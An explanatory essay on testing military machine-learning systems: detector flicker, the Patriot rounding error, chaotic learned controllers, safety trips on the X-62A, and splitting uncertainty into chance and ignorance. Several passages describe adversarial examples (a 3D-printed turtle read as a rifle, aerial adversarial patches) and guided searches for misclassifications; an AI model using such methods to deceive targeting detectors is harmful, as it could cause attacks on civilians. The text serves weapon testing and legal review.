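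### Why a repeatable model flickers

A moving camera gives the network a new input with every frame. Suppose a detector reports a target when its score is above 0.50, and five successive frames of a parked truck score 0.53, 0.51, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.49. The operator's screen shows target, target, nothing, target, nothing. Replaying the five frames would give the same five answers, even though the sequence would look random to anybody watching.

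*Albireo* (2026), which presents a system for running video detectors on small computers, uses the term "detector flicker" for a brief miss of an object that is still in view. Partial cover, a change of light, motion blur or a change in apparent size can each push a score below the threshold for one frame. A tracker that drops a vehicle after one miss, then waits for several detections before accepting it again, turns a one-frame miss into a gap of several frames. *Albireo*'s tracker avoids this by showing the vehicle's predicted position for a short time. This steadies the display, but some of the boxes mark vehicles that the detector missed in that frame, so testers should also save the detector's raw output.

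*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (Jamwal, 2026) measured flicker in a model that labels every pixel of drone footage as road, building and so on. From one sampled frame to the next, 30.25% of pixels changed label. Some of this was expected because the camera had moved and the same pixel now showed a different spot. Jamwal therefore used depth measurements and camera positions to match spots on the ground, and 26.24% of the labels still changed. The frames were sampled at intervals, and some matches may have been slightly off, so a detector tracking one truck at full frame rate could flicker much less.

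In the same study, Jamwal divided the scenes into small cubes and checked how well the labels for each cube agreed over time. The average agreement was 0.957, but this is weak evidence of stability because a cube appeared in only about one and a half frames on average, and a cube that appears once has no later label to compare. For the same reason, any detector will look stable in a trial that photographs each vehicle only once.

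People can describe flicker with frequencies, for example that the detector marked the truck in 70% of frames, but that figure describes only that flight. On another path, every frame might fall on the same side of the decision boundary, and the detector would mark the truck in all of them or none.

### Errors that hold steady

Combining several frames helps when errors come and go, but not when the answer stays wrong from every side. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a specially designed surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two, though it recognised an ordinary printed turtle almost every time. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found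 that an older aerial detector was still vulnerable to deliberate deception outdoors, and that simulation hadn't correctly predicted the outdoor results.

In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) worry that an enemy could exploit such results to cause friendly fire or attacks on civilians. They also discuss the International Committee of the Red Cross's recommendation to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They argue that a system that meets this standard may "abruptly lose these properties" under attack.

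That is right about the weapon in use, but it could mislead a reader about the network. Altering the scene in front of a frozen network changes neither its weights nor its output for any given input. The assumption about which inputs the weapon will meet fails instead. (Amoroso and colleagues also discuss enemies who corrupt the training data, which changes the network, but before it is frozen.) Calling a targeting model "predictable" therefore means little without specifying which inputs the word covers, and whether they include scenes that an enemy has arranged.

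The proposed safeguard is a human operator, who would never mistake a slightly altered bus for an ostrich. This seems sound as long as the operator has time to look at the picture itself and does so. Ollikka and colleagues found that people's advantage over neural networks in recognising objects in unusual poses disappeared when they saw the image only briefly, so an operator with a second to approve a strike may do no better than the detector.

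### Searching for wrong answers

A tester usually starts with a vehicle that the model labels correctly and changes one thing at a time, such as heading, camera height, range, light or background. The tester then tries combinations. If two neighbouring settings give different labels, the tester can locate the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between them. Seven halvings narrow a ten-degree gap to less than a tenth of a degree. Finally, the tester photographs a real vehicle in some of the settings where the model failed, to check that the computer graphics didn't cause the error.

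Computers can run a search like this quickly. Combining 36 headings, 9 camera heights, 10 ranges, 6 kinds of light and 20 backgrounds gives 388,800 pictures of one tank. At 100 pictures per second, the run takes about 65 minutes. Adding five more factors with ten settings each, such as mud, smoke or the angle of the turret, would lengthen it to more than twelve years, so with more than a handful of factors the tester has to test a sample of the combinations.

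Sampling works better when it is guided. When Alcorn and colleagues tried to produce specific wrong labels, random search succeeded in a median of 78% of attempts, compared with 92% for a search that followed changes in the classifier's scores. Good searches also include partly hidden objects. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) describes a test of nine versions of CLIP, a model that links images to text, on 18 types of military vehicle. The researchers covered parts of each picture in five ways, three with a single continuous patch and two with scattered patches.

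Any such search has gaps. A search in steps of ten degrees can miss an error that spans only three, and a grid will almost certainly miss a narrow pocket of the kind Szegedy and colleagues found. The larger gaps come from things that nobody thought to vary. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) note that an existing drone dataset of military scenes has no thermal or night-time images. A tester who relied on it could vary pose and background for months without learning anything about how the weapon behaves after dark. Colour and material are also easy to overlook. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) reports that vision-language models described common objects well but did much worse on 3D-printed copies with the same shape and different surfaces.

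### An older error in readable code

Ordinary deterministic software can also surprise people. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to a rounding error.

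The Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted this count into a number with a fractional part, using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so each tenth of a second was off by about a ten-millionth of a second. The error grew for as long as the system stayed on, and it shifted the area of sky where the radar looked for the target.

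| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The target fell outside the area after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. A replay test that restored the radar data but started from a fresh clock would have missed the error, because it depended on the system's internal state.

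The Patriot failure may have been unforeseeable at first, because the designers expected the system to run for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft and cruise missiles. But on 11 February the project office received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Project officials told GAO that tracking failed at a shift of 50%. Since the shift grew steadily with time, one multiplication would have given the limit of 20 hours, but nobody in the Army did it. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the failure. Restarting the computer, which took up to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

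Machine learning makes each of these stages harder. GAO's staff could read the program and point to the instructions that lost precision. When a network marks a bus as a tank, every multiplication and addition may be correct, leaving no single faulty step to find. There is also no written definition of a tank to check the steps against, only the training examples.

The Patriot's error also followed a rule, so two measurements would have been enough to predict the rest. The classifier's errors on Alcorn and colleagues' fire truck follow no such rule, so knowing that it fails when the truck tilts one way is little help in predicting what it will do when the truck tilts another way, or when it is shown a different truck.

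Repairs to a neural network are also less certain. The Army corrected the time calculation, and GAO could check the correction by repeating it for longer running times. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a classifier on pictures of their 30 objects in odd positions, its error rate on new positions of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven objects they had kept out of the training, it was still wrong 89.2% of the time.

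A tester can run a network on hundreds of thousands of pictures in an afternoon, and can rerun any failure exactly if somebody has kept the input. Nobody had kept it at Dhahran, because the Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders declined to attach external ones for fear that they would shut the system down. The Israelis noticed the shift because they used recorders. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argue that military models need a record linking inputs to actions, because people will be able to analyse most engagements only afterwards. Without a recording, investigators could still read the Patriot's code, but with a neural network they would have to guess which picture to try.

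## Judging control models whose outputs change their next inputs

If a targeting model mislabels a truck in one frame, the camera still records the same truck in the next. A control model's mistakes, by contrast, affect its later inputs, because its commands move the vehicle and the sensors take their next readings from its new position. Suppose a drone is one metre to the right of its planned path and the network commands a roll to the left. A tenth of a second later, the drone has banked and moved slightly, and its new angle and position become the network's next inputs. A stronger first command would have changed every later reading.

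Engineers use the term "policy" for the rule that turns readings into commands. They call the circuit of network, vehicle and sensors a "closed loop". Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts the network's weights to increase that reward. A tester can't simply list the inputs such a network will receive, because they depend partly on what the network does.

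### Whether the controller draws its commands at random

During training the program needs to try different actions, so it commonly uses a stochastic policy. For each reading, the network outputs the average and spread of a distribution, and the program draws the command from it at random. With an average roll rate of 10 degrees per second and a standard deviation of 2, the same reading might produce 11.3 on one attempt and 8.9 on the next. After training, developers can make the policy deterministic by always using the average, or the most probable action if the policy chooses from a short list. Young and Pugeault (2026) did this in *GIFT*, using "the deterministic version" of their trained policies to produce reference runs.

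A fielded controller may still sample its actions at random. In Stable Baselines3, a popular library for reinforcement learning, the function that returns an action samples from a stochastic policy unless the programmer sets an option. A written description may not show whether a controller does this. Edwards Air Force Base, where the US Air Force tested an AI pilot in dogfights, credits the project with showing that "non-deterministic artificial intelligence" can be safe in aerospace. That could mean that the software drew its commands at random, or only that people found them hard to predict.

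Replaying a single saved reading through the model several times usually shows whether its commands vary for the same input, and why. Commands that scatter around an average suggest sampling, while differences only in the last few digits suggest rounding.

A stochastic policy is sometimes no harder to foresee than a deterministic one. If the vehicle is stable, small random errors in roll rate largely cancel out, so a tester may be able to forecast its path quite well.

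### How tiny differences grow

Deterministic chaos is behaviour that follows fixed rules but is so sensitive to its starting point that nobody can forecast it for long. For example, a drone might patrol a circular road 1,000 metres long. At each stop, its program doubles the drone's distance from the gate, subtracts 1,000 if the result is 1,000 or more, and sends the drone to that point. The table shows the positions of two such drones that start one metre apart.

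| Stop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drone (m) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 600 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Second drone (m) | 101 | 202 | 404 | 808 | 616 | 232 | 464 | 928 | 856 | 712 |
| Gap (m) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

After nine stops the drones are on opposite sides of the circle. The program contains no randomness, so anyone who knows the exact starting point can work out every stop. Someone who knows it only to the nearest metre can be certain that the drone will be on the road at the ninth stop, but can't say where.

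The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast such gaps grow:

gap after time t ≈ gap at the start × e^(λt)

Here e is about 2.718. Nearby paths separate if λ is positive and come together if it is negative. The patrol's gap doubles at every stop, so its λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per stop. Strictly, λ is an average over a long run for a vanishingly small starting gap. A system with many variables has several exponents, and the largest matters most.

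Suppose a hypothetical attack drone has λ = 0.5 per second, and two of its flights start one millimetre apart. The gap grows to 12 millimetres after five seconds, 15 centimetres after ten and 1.8 metres after fifteen. If the growth continues unchecked, the gap is about 22 metres after 20 seconds. Another 20 seconds at the same rate would widen it to 485 kilometres, so in practice the growth levels off, at the latest when the gap is as wide as the area to which the controller confines the drone.

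*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats 1/λ, called the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions are effectively meaningless. For this drone that would be two seconds, which seems too pessimistic, because by then a one-millimetre error has grown to only 2.7 millimetres. A tester can get a more useful figure by deciding how large an error is tolerable:

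time until the forecast fails ≈ ln(tolerable error ÷ starting error) ÷ λ

The forecast lasts 17 seconds if the tolerable error is five metres and the starting error is one millimetre. Measuring the starting position ten times more accurately adds only 4.6 seconds. If the tester knows the starting position only to within a metre, as is more likely outdoors, the forecast lasts 3.2 seconds.

A positive λ therefore makes single paths unforeseeable, but those paths may still stay within set limits. A drone may weave differently on every approach and still stay below 100 metres, remain inside its assigned area, and finish at the same truck. It may also break one of those limits on some of its paths. λ doesn't measure this, so the tester has to check each limit separately. How far paths diverge also depends on the length of the flight. At λ = 0.5, a gap grows only about 4.5 times if the controller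 takes over for the last three seconds, whereas a controller that circles for twenty minutes leaves plenty of time for any small difference to reach its full effect.

### Chaos in simulated robots

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ for trained controllers in seven simulated tasks. Three were simple, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other four were making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. They trained three controllers per task with each of three standard methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They then shifted each of 20 starting states by one ten-thousandth of a unit and followed the effect over 1,000 steps.

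All three methods produced chaotic motion in all four harder tasks. SAC and TD3 were stable in the simple ones, where Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. λ was zero in every task when the controller did nothing, so the sensitivity came from the network's interaction with the robot. (The comparison flatters the passive robot, which presumably falls over and stays there.)

Young and Pugeault called a system chaotic if its largest exponent was positive but the sum of all its exponents was negative. The largest exponent gives the speed at which a small ball of possible starting states stretches, and the sum shows whether the ball's volume grows or shrinks. If the ball stretches while its volume shrinks, the paths separate but stay within a limited region, as on the circular road.

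The chaos did little harm in some tasks. Dreamer V3 scored about 979 out of 1,000 at balancing the pole, even though nobody could have forecast the cart's exact motion for long. It affected the result in others, such as the walker task, where changing the torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the walker's motion diverge after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably between runs. A controller with a good average score can therefore still do badly from some starting states.

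As a remedy, they penalised Dreamer V3 during training whenever its predictions of the next few steps disagreed with one another. This reduced λ in six of the seven tasks, but brought it below zero in only one. In the walking task, λ fell only from 0.161 to 0.141. In the pole task that starts with the pole hanging down, it rose from 0.015 to 0.024.

*GIFT* describes a more effective method. Young and Pugeault argue that chaos arises partly because the reward leaves much of the motion unconstrained. The reward for making a humanoid robot walk, for instance, depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so its limbs can move in many ways that score equally well. They ran each trained controller from 128 starts, picked the run with the highest score, and trained the controller further with a reward for staying close to that run.

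For controllers trained with SAC, λ fell by a factor of 8 to 56. In the humanoid walking task it went from 0.192 to 0.0034, and the score rose slightly because the robot fell over less often. Young and Pugeault report a similar reduction, roughly tenfold, for a second method, PPO, but their own results show λ falling by a factor of about three at most and rising in one of the six tasks. The PPO humanoids also barely worked. At standing, they scored 84 out of 1,000 before the extra training and 13 after it, while their λ fell to a third of its earlier value. A robot lying on the floor is very predictable, so a low λ is useful only if the controller also performs its task.

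λ stayed positive in every *GIFT* experiment, so small differences still grew, only more slowly. The method may also work poorly from starts far from those used to choose the reference run. These are simulated robots whose feet strike the ground, and such contacts probably make them more sensitive than an aircraft in smooth air. The results show that a learned controller can be chaotic, but they can't tell a reviewer whether a particular drone is.

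### How flight software limits a learned pilot

The best-documented machine-learning pilot flew the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight controls. The software learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In September 2023 it flew against a human pilot in another F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour.

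In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe how their test software on the X-62A aircraft sent commands for roll rate and load factor, the number of g's the aircraft pulls. Conventional software then worked out how far to move each control surface. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation of the same aircraft in which a neural network supplied these two commands and a throttle setting, and a separate program corrected them to avoid a collision.

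The X-62A also has a system of what its engineers call safety trips. The Air Current reports that this system, which engineers first proved in the 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. These limits restrict where the learned pilot can go, though they don't make its path easier to foresee.

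A trip ends the experiment, so Singletary and colleagues tried a gentler method. Their program blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command sent = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup command

The weight w is close to zero when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises to one at the limit. Tests in September 2024 covered 14 scenarios in five flights, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet. For load factor, the program simply capped the command at 4 g. The aircraft briefly exceeded that cap by a fraction of a g because it took time to respond. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a stated limit applies to the commands or to the measured motion. The flights did not include a learned pilot, though the method doesn't depend on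 where the commands come from.

The pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is encouraging, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to the Edwards account, and made some revisions in as little as a day (Breaking Defense, 2024). The flights therefore tested a series of slightly different systems, so an early success is weaker evidence about the final version.

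AI pilots trained by machine learning have since flown more ordinary fighters. In 2025 Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E in three tests with simulated weapons (The War Zone, *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025). Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, according to Osborne's *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen*, and a safety pilot was on standby. The public accounts give few details of how the Gripen's own software limits Centaur's commands, so a reviewer would have to ask Saab. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with its core software unchanged. The pilot can switch between human and AI control.

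Uncrewed fighters have no pilot aboard to take over from the software. The US Air Force's new combat drones, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, divide the work between mission autonomy, which carries out tactical tasks, and flight autonomy, which flies the aircraft. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the aircraft's manufacturer has to integrate the two. A reviewer can't tell from either name which parts are neural networks. These aircraft are close to being usable weapons. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

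The software meant to keep the aircraft safe can also fail. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Testers need to examine the limiting software as carefully as the learned controller, and test the two together.

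### Testing the loop

The tester first replays recorded sensor readings to the controller alone. If developers later retrain the network, the recording is valid only until the new version gives a different command. That command would have moved the vehicle somewhere else, so the later readings no longer show what the vehicle's sensors would have picked up.

The tester then connects the controller and its flight software to a simulator and runs the simulation several times with the same starting state and wind. These runs should be identical. If they differ even though the replay gave the same outputs each time, the randomness probably comes from the simulator or the timing between programs.

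Next, the tester might do 200 runs from slightly different starting conditions and record how far apart the paths are at each moment. The differences should be about as large as the errors the crew can't avoid in the field, perhaps a metre in position, a tenth of a degree in heading and a few milliseconds in timing. If the typical gap grows from one centimetre at two seconds to 20 centimetres at eight, λ is roughly ln(20) ÷ 6, or 0.5 per second. This estimate works only while the gap is small. For each run, the tester also records the greatest height, closest approach to the boundary and point of impact.

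| Replay of the controller alone | Runs from slightly varied starts | What the tester can report |
|---|---|---|
| Commands repeat | Paths stay close together | The path is foreseeable near the starts tested |
| Commands repeat | Paths separate, and every run stays within the limits | Single paths are unforeseeable, and the limits held in these runs |
| Commands repeat | Paths separate, and some runs break a limit | The limit can fail, and the tester can repeat each failure from its saved start |
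| Commands vary | Any result | The controller adds randomness, so each start needs many runs |

Centaur's testers varied its starting distance, speed and angle, and in some scenarios cut off its command-and-control data. These large changes test whether the agent can cope with different fights. Comparing one run from each scenario doesn't show how far two nearly identical fights would diverge, which requires small variations around a single start.

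Testers can also replay a controller's recorded commands with the controller disconnected. *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) describes this test on a controller that had learned to reduce drag on a blunt object in turbulent flow. The same commands worked markedly worse from a different starting condition, which showed that the controller had been responding to the flow rather than just repeating a fixed routine. For a weapon, a similar result would mean that commands recorded on one good flight are a poor guide to the next flight.

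Simulated paths may stay closer together than real ones, because a simulator can leave out gusts and sensor faults. Testers should therefore fly at least one scenario repeatedly and compare the real spread with the simulated one. This matters for systems that rely on live sensors, such as the AI agents on the X-62A, which used data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026 (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). Repeated flights can also help testers compare suppliers. *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (ASDNews, 2026) describes a drone that switched from one company's mission software to another's in mid-air and repeated the same test points. From one pass with each program, testers can't tell whether a difference comes from the programs or from the spread that either would show on its own, so they would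 need to repeat each test point several times with both.

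## Deciding whether the remaining uncertainty is chance or ignorance

Testers who know that a network repeats its outputs still can't predict everything the weapon will do on a particular mission. More tests would remove some of the remaining uncertainty but not all of it. To classify this uncertainty, testers need to ask who is uncertain about what, what that person already knows, and what further knowledge would settle the matter. The uncertainty is epistemic if somebody could realistically get that knowledge before the decision. Otherwise, it makes sense to treat it as aleatory and describe it with frequencies.

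Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance can depend on who is looking at the event. A commander can't know before launch what noise will appear in the camera image, but an investigator with the recording can read every pixel. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes this a general rule for machine learning. It treats uncertainty as reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data or extra measurements, so the same uncertainty may be aleatory (chance) in one setting and epistemic (ignorance) in another.

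The uncertain party is usually outside the machine. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) separates the AI system from a predictor, which is a person or another program that forecasts whether the system will succeed. It defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average forecasting error that any predictor can achieve with given methods and a given budget. One example compares forecasts for AI agents in a simulated navigation contest, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, which is zero for perfect forecasts. On the same contest results, always forecasting the more common result scored 0.453, using each agent's past success rate scored 0.176, and using the agent's identity together with details of the task scored 0.148.

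A predictor doesn't always need to forecast everything the system does. Nobody can foresee every turn of a self-driving car's steering wheel, but a passenger mainly wants to know whether the car will arrive safely. Similarly, a legal reviewer may not need a detector's exact score for every frame, as long as it is possible to say when the detector will mark a civilian vehicle as a target. (Being predictable is also different from being good. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a classifier that is always wrong is perfectly predictable.)

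### Sorting the uncertainty in one engagement

Suppose a drone with a frozen detector is about to approach a vehicle on a road at dusk.

| Source of uncertainty | Who is uncertain, and about what | What would remove it | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The commander, before launch, about the exact pixel values | Nothing available in time | Chance |
| Ambiguous image | The operator, about whether a blob twelve pixels long is a tank or a truck | A closer pass or a thermal camera | Chance if this image is all there is, otherwise ignorance |
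| Untested vehicle type | The tester, about how the detector will label a milk tanker | Running pictures of milk tankers | Ignorance |
| Unknown weights | The legal reviewer, about which network the supplier installed | A copy of the file | Ignorance |

Even the sensor noise involves some ignorance, because testers must estimate how often each level of noise occurs. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind pressing on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past measurements, and more measurements would improve the estimate.

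The ambiguous image is the hardest case to classify as chance or ignorance. The operator is uncertain about the vehicle, not the detector's output, and more training pictures won't help if a tank and a truck look identical at that distance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how another measurement can help, using two groups of points that overlap when plotted by one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Adding a thermal camera to the drone can resolve some ambiguous images, but it also introduces a range of thermal images that nobody has tested.

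### What a confidence score is

Detectors usually report a confidence between 0 and 1. The hand-worked detector produced a plain score, which a standard formula converts:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The tank had a score of 3, so its confidence is 0.95. The detector calculates both numbers by arithmetic and will mark the same measurements as a target every time, so the 0.95 is not the chance that it will mark the tank as a target.

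Developers can change the confidence without changing any decision. If they double every score, the tank's score rises from 3 to 6 and its confidence from 0.95 to 0.998, but every vehicle stays on the same side of the boundary. Testers can check whether about 95% of the vehicles given a confidence of 0.95 really are targets, but the result would describe the vehicles as a group. Under the original scoring, the long bus scores 5 and gets a confidence of 0.993, so the detector gives its mistake a higher confidence than it gives the tank.

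Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a standard network as capturing "aleatoric but no epistemic uncertainty". It gives a probability for each answer but does not indicate how far to trust those probabilities. A probability of 50% could describe either a coin toss or a guess between two possible meanings of the Swahili word "kichwa".

### Splitting the uncertainty with two detectors

To estimate the missing part, developers can compare several networks that fit the same data. The usual method measures uncertainty by entropy. For a detector that gives "target" a probability p, this is

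H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 0.5. The standard decomposition is then

total predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The total predictive entropy is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. The expected entropy is the average of the networks' individual entropies. Researchers usually read the expected entropy as aleatory, because it is high when the individual networks are undecided. The mutual information is the total predictive entropy minus the expected entropy. It measures how much the right answer for this input would reveal about which network to believe, and researchers usually read it as epistemic.

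The two hand-worked detectors agreed on every car and tank in the test. Detector A's score is h1 + 2·h2 − 3, and Detector B's is 3·h2 − 3. The table also includes a warm van, five metres long with a heat of 3.5, which both detectors score at exactly zero.

| Vehicle | A's probability of "target" | B's probability of "target" | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
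| Tank | 0.953 | 0.818 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Warm van | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Long bus | 0.993 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

For the bus, the average probability is 0.520, which has an entropy of almost exactly one bit. The detectors' individual entropies are 0.06 and 0.28 bits, which average 0.17 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.83 bits.

The van and the bus have the same total uncertainty but need different remedies. Both detectors give the van close to even odds of being a target, so learning what it is wouldn't favour either detector, and only a better sensor would help with the next van. The detectors disagree about the bus, so learning what it is would show which one to trust more. If somebody confirms that the bus isn't a target, an outcome to which Detector A gave a probability of 0.007 and Detector B gave 0.953, a tester who began with equal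 trust in both should now put 99.3% of that trust in Detector B.

A single frozen network isn't enough to estimate the mutual information. The average of one probability is that same probability, so the total entropy equals the expected entropy, and the mutual information, which is the difference between them, is zero for every input, including the bus. It is zero only because there are no other networks to compare. A supplier who offers one network's confidence scores as a measure of how well it copes with novel inputs has left out the mutual information, the part of the uncertainty that matters most.

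Developers can train several networks, known as an ensemble, and compare their outputs, but the networks may all make the same mistakes. If the developers had trained two near-copies of Detector A, both would have confidently marked the bus as a target, and the mutual information would have been close to zero. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that current methods miss such errors, which come from a bias built into the model. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that under some kinds of training, disagreement within an ensemble falls to zero while the ignorance remains. Under another kind, disagreement reflects the size of the random starting weights. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the epistemic term can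 also shrink as models get larger, even if the gaps in the training data remain. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate an input, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

The split also depends on the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variances instead of entropies, partly because mutual information isn't highest when ignorance is complete. For the long bus, disagreement between the detectors accounts for 90% of the uncertainty when calculated with variances and 83% with entropies.

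An outside predictor can use information that the network never receives, such as the drone's height or the time of day. In one test that Zhou and colleagues describe, researchers trained a separate program to predict when GPT-3 language models, now several generations old, would fail at tidying up data. By rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The models' own confidence gave slightly better predictions but required running the models first.

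### Whether the labels depend on the model

Engineers argued about how to separate chance from ignorance long before neural networks became common. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic (ignorance) if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (chance) otherwise. The label therefore depends on the model and the person using it. They still consider the distinction worthwhile because it shows which uncertainties people could reduce, and because shared ignorance makes events statistically dependent.

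Suppose ten drones with the same detector each meet an identical bus under identical conditions, and a tester puts the probability that a drone will mark the bus as a target at 1%. If this reflects independent chance in each drone, the probability that all ten will mark it is one in a hundred billion billion. If it reflects the tester's ignorance about how the frozen network treats such buses, either all ten will mark it or none will, and the probability that all ten will is 1%. The expected number of errors is 0.1 in both cases, so a commander who looks only at the average won't see the difference.

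Whether an uncertainty is labelled chance or ignorance matters much less when the label affects no decision. PNNL, an American national laboratory, found it hard to label uncertain inputs in a safety analysis built on a deterministic model. Its report mentions the view that such ambiguity is unimportant if it doesn't affect the findings that decisions rely on, and its analysts set out to check whether relabelling would change their own findings. Weapon testers could do the same by working out the result under both labels.

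### The objection that researchers use the terms inconsistently

More recent critics think that machine-learning researchers have given "aleatoric" and "epistemic" too many meanings. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), show that "aleatoric" has stood for the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, the uncertainty left after infinite training, and the expected entropy, which can coincide but generally differ. Mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty infinite data would remove, and the estimate can be far off when data are scarce. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that popular definitions contradict each other and proposes a spectrum of uncertainties instead.

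Robin Young proves one such contradiction. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, while its usual measure is the mutual information. Young imagines a hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, that determines the right answer in one place but has no effect anywhere else. If all the training data come from elsewhere, even a billion examples reveal nothing about the switch, although a single example from that place would reveal its position. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic when measured by the mutual information, but not under the textbook definition, because more data of the same kind never reduces it.

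The untested vehicle is an example of this. If testers record only whether each answer was right, they can distinguish Detector A from Detector B by testing one long bus, but not by testing a million more cars and tanks like the ones already tested. Data with very few long buses don't help much, because if one vehicle in 10,000 is a long bus, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen vehicles has less than a 10% chance of including any. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that requires data from somewhere else.

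The critics seem right that "epistemic" alone is too vague for a test report, where "nobody has run pictures of milk tankers" is more useful than "epistemic uncertainty is high". Their objections don't undermine the sorting procedure, which already involves identifying the missing knowledge. There is also some evidence that the distinction is real. In the experiments in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate helped identify wrong predictions, while the aleatory estimate was nearly identical for right and wrong ones.

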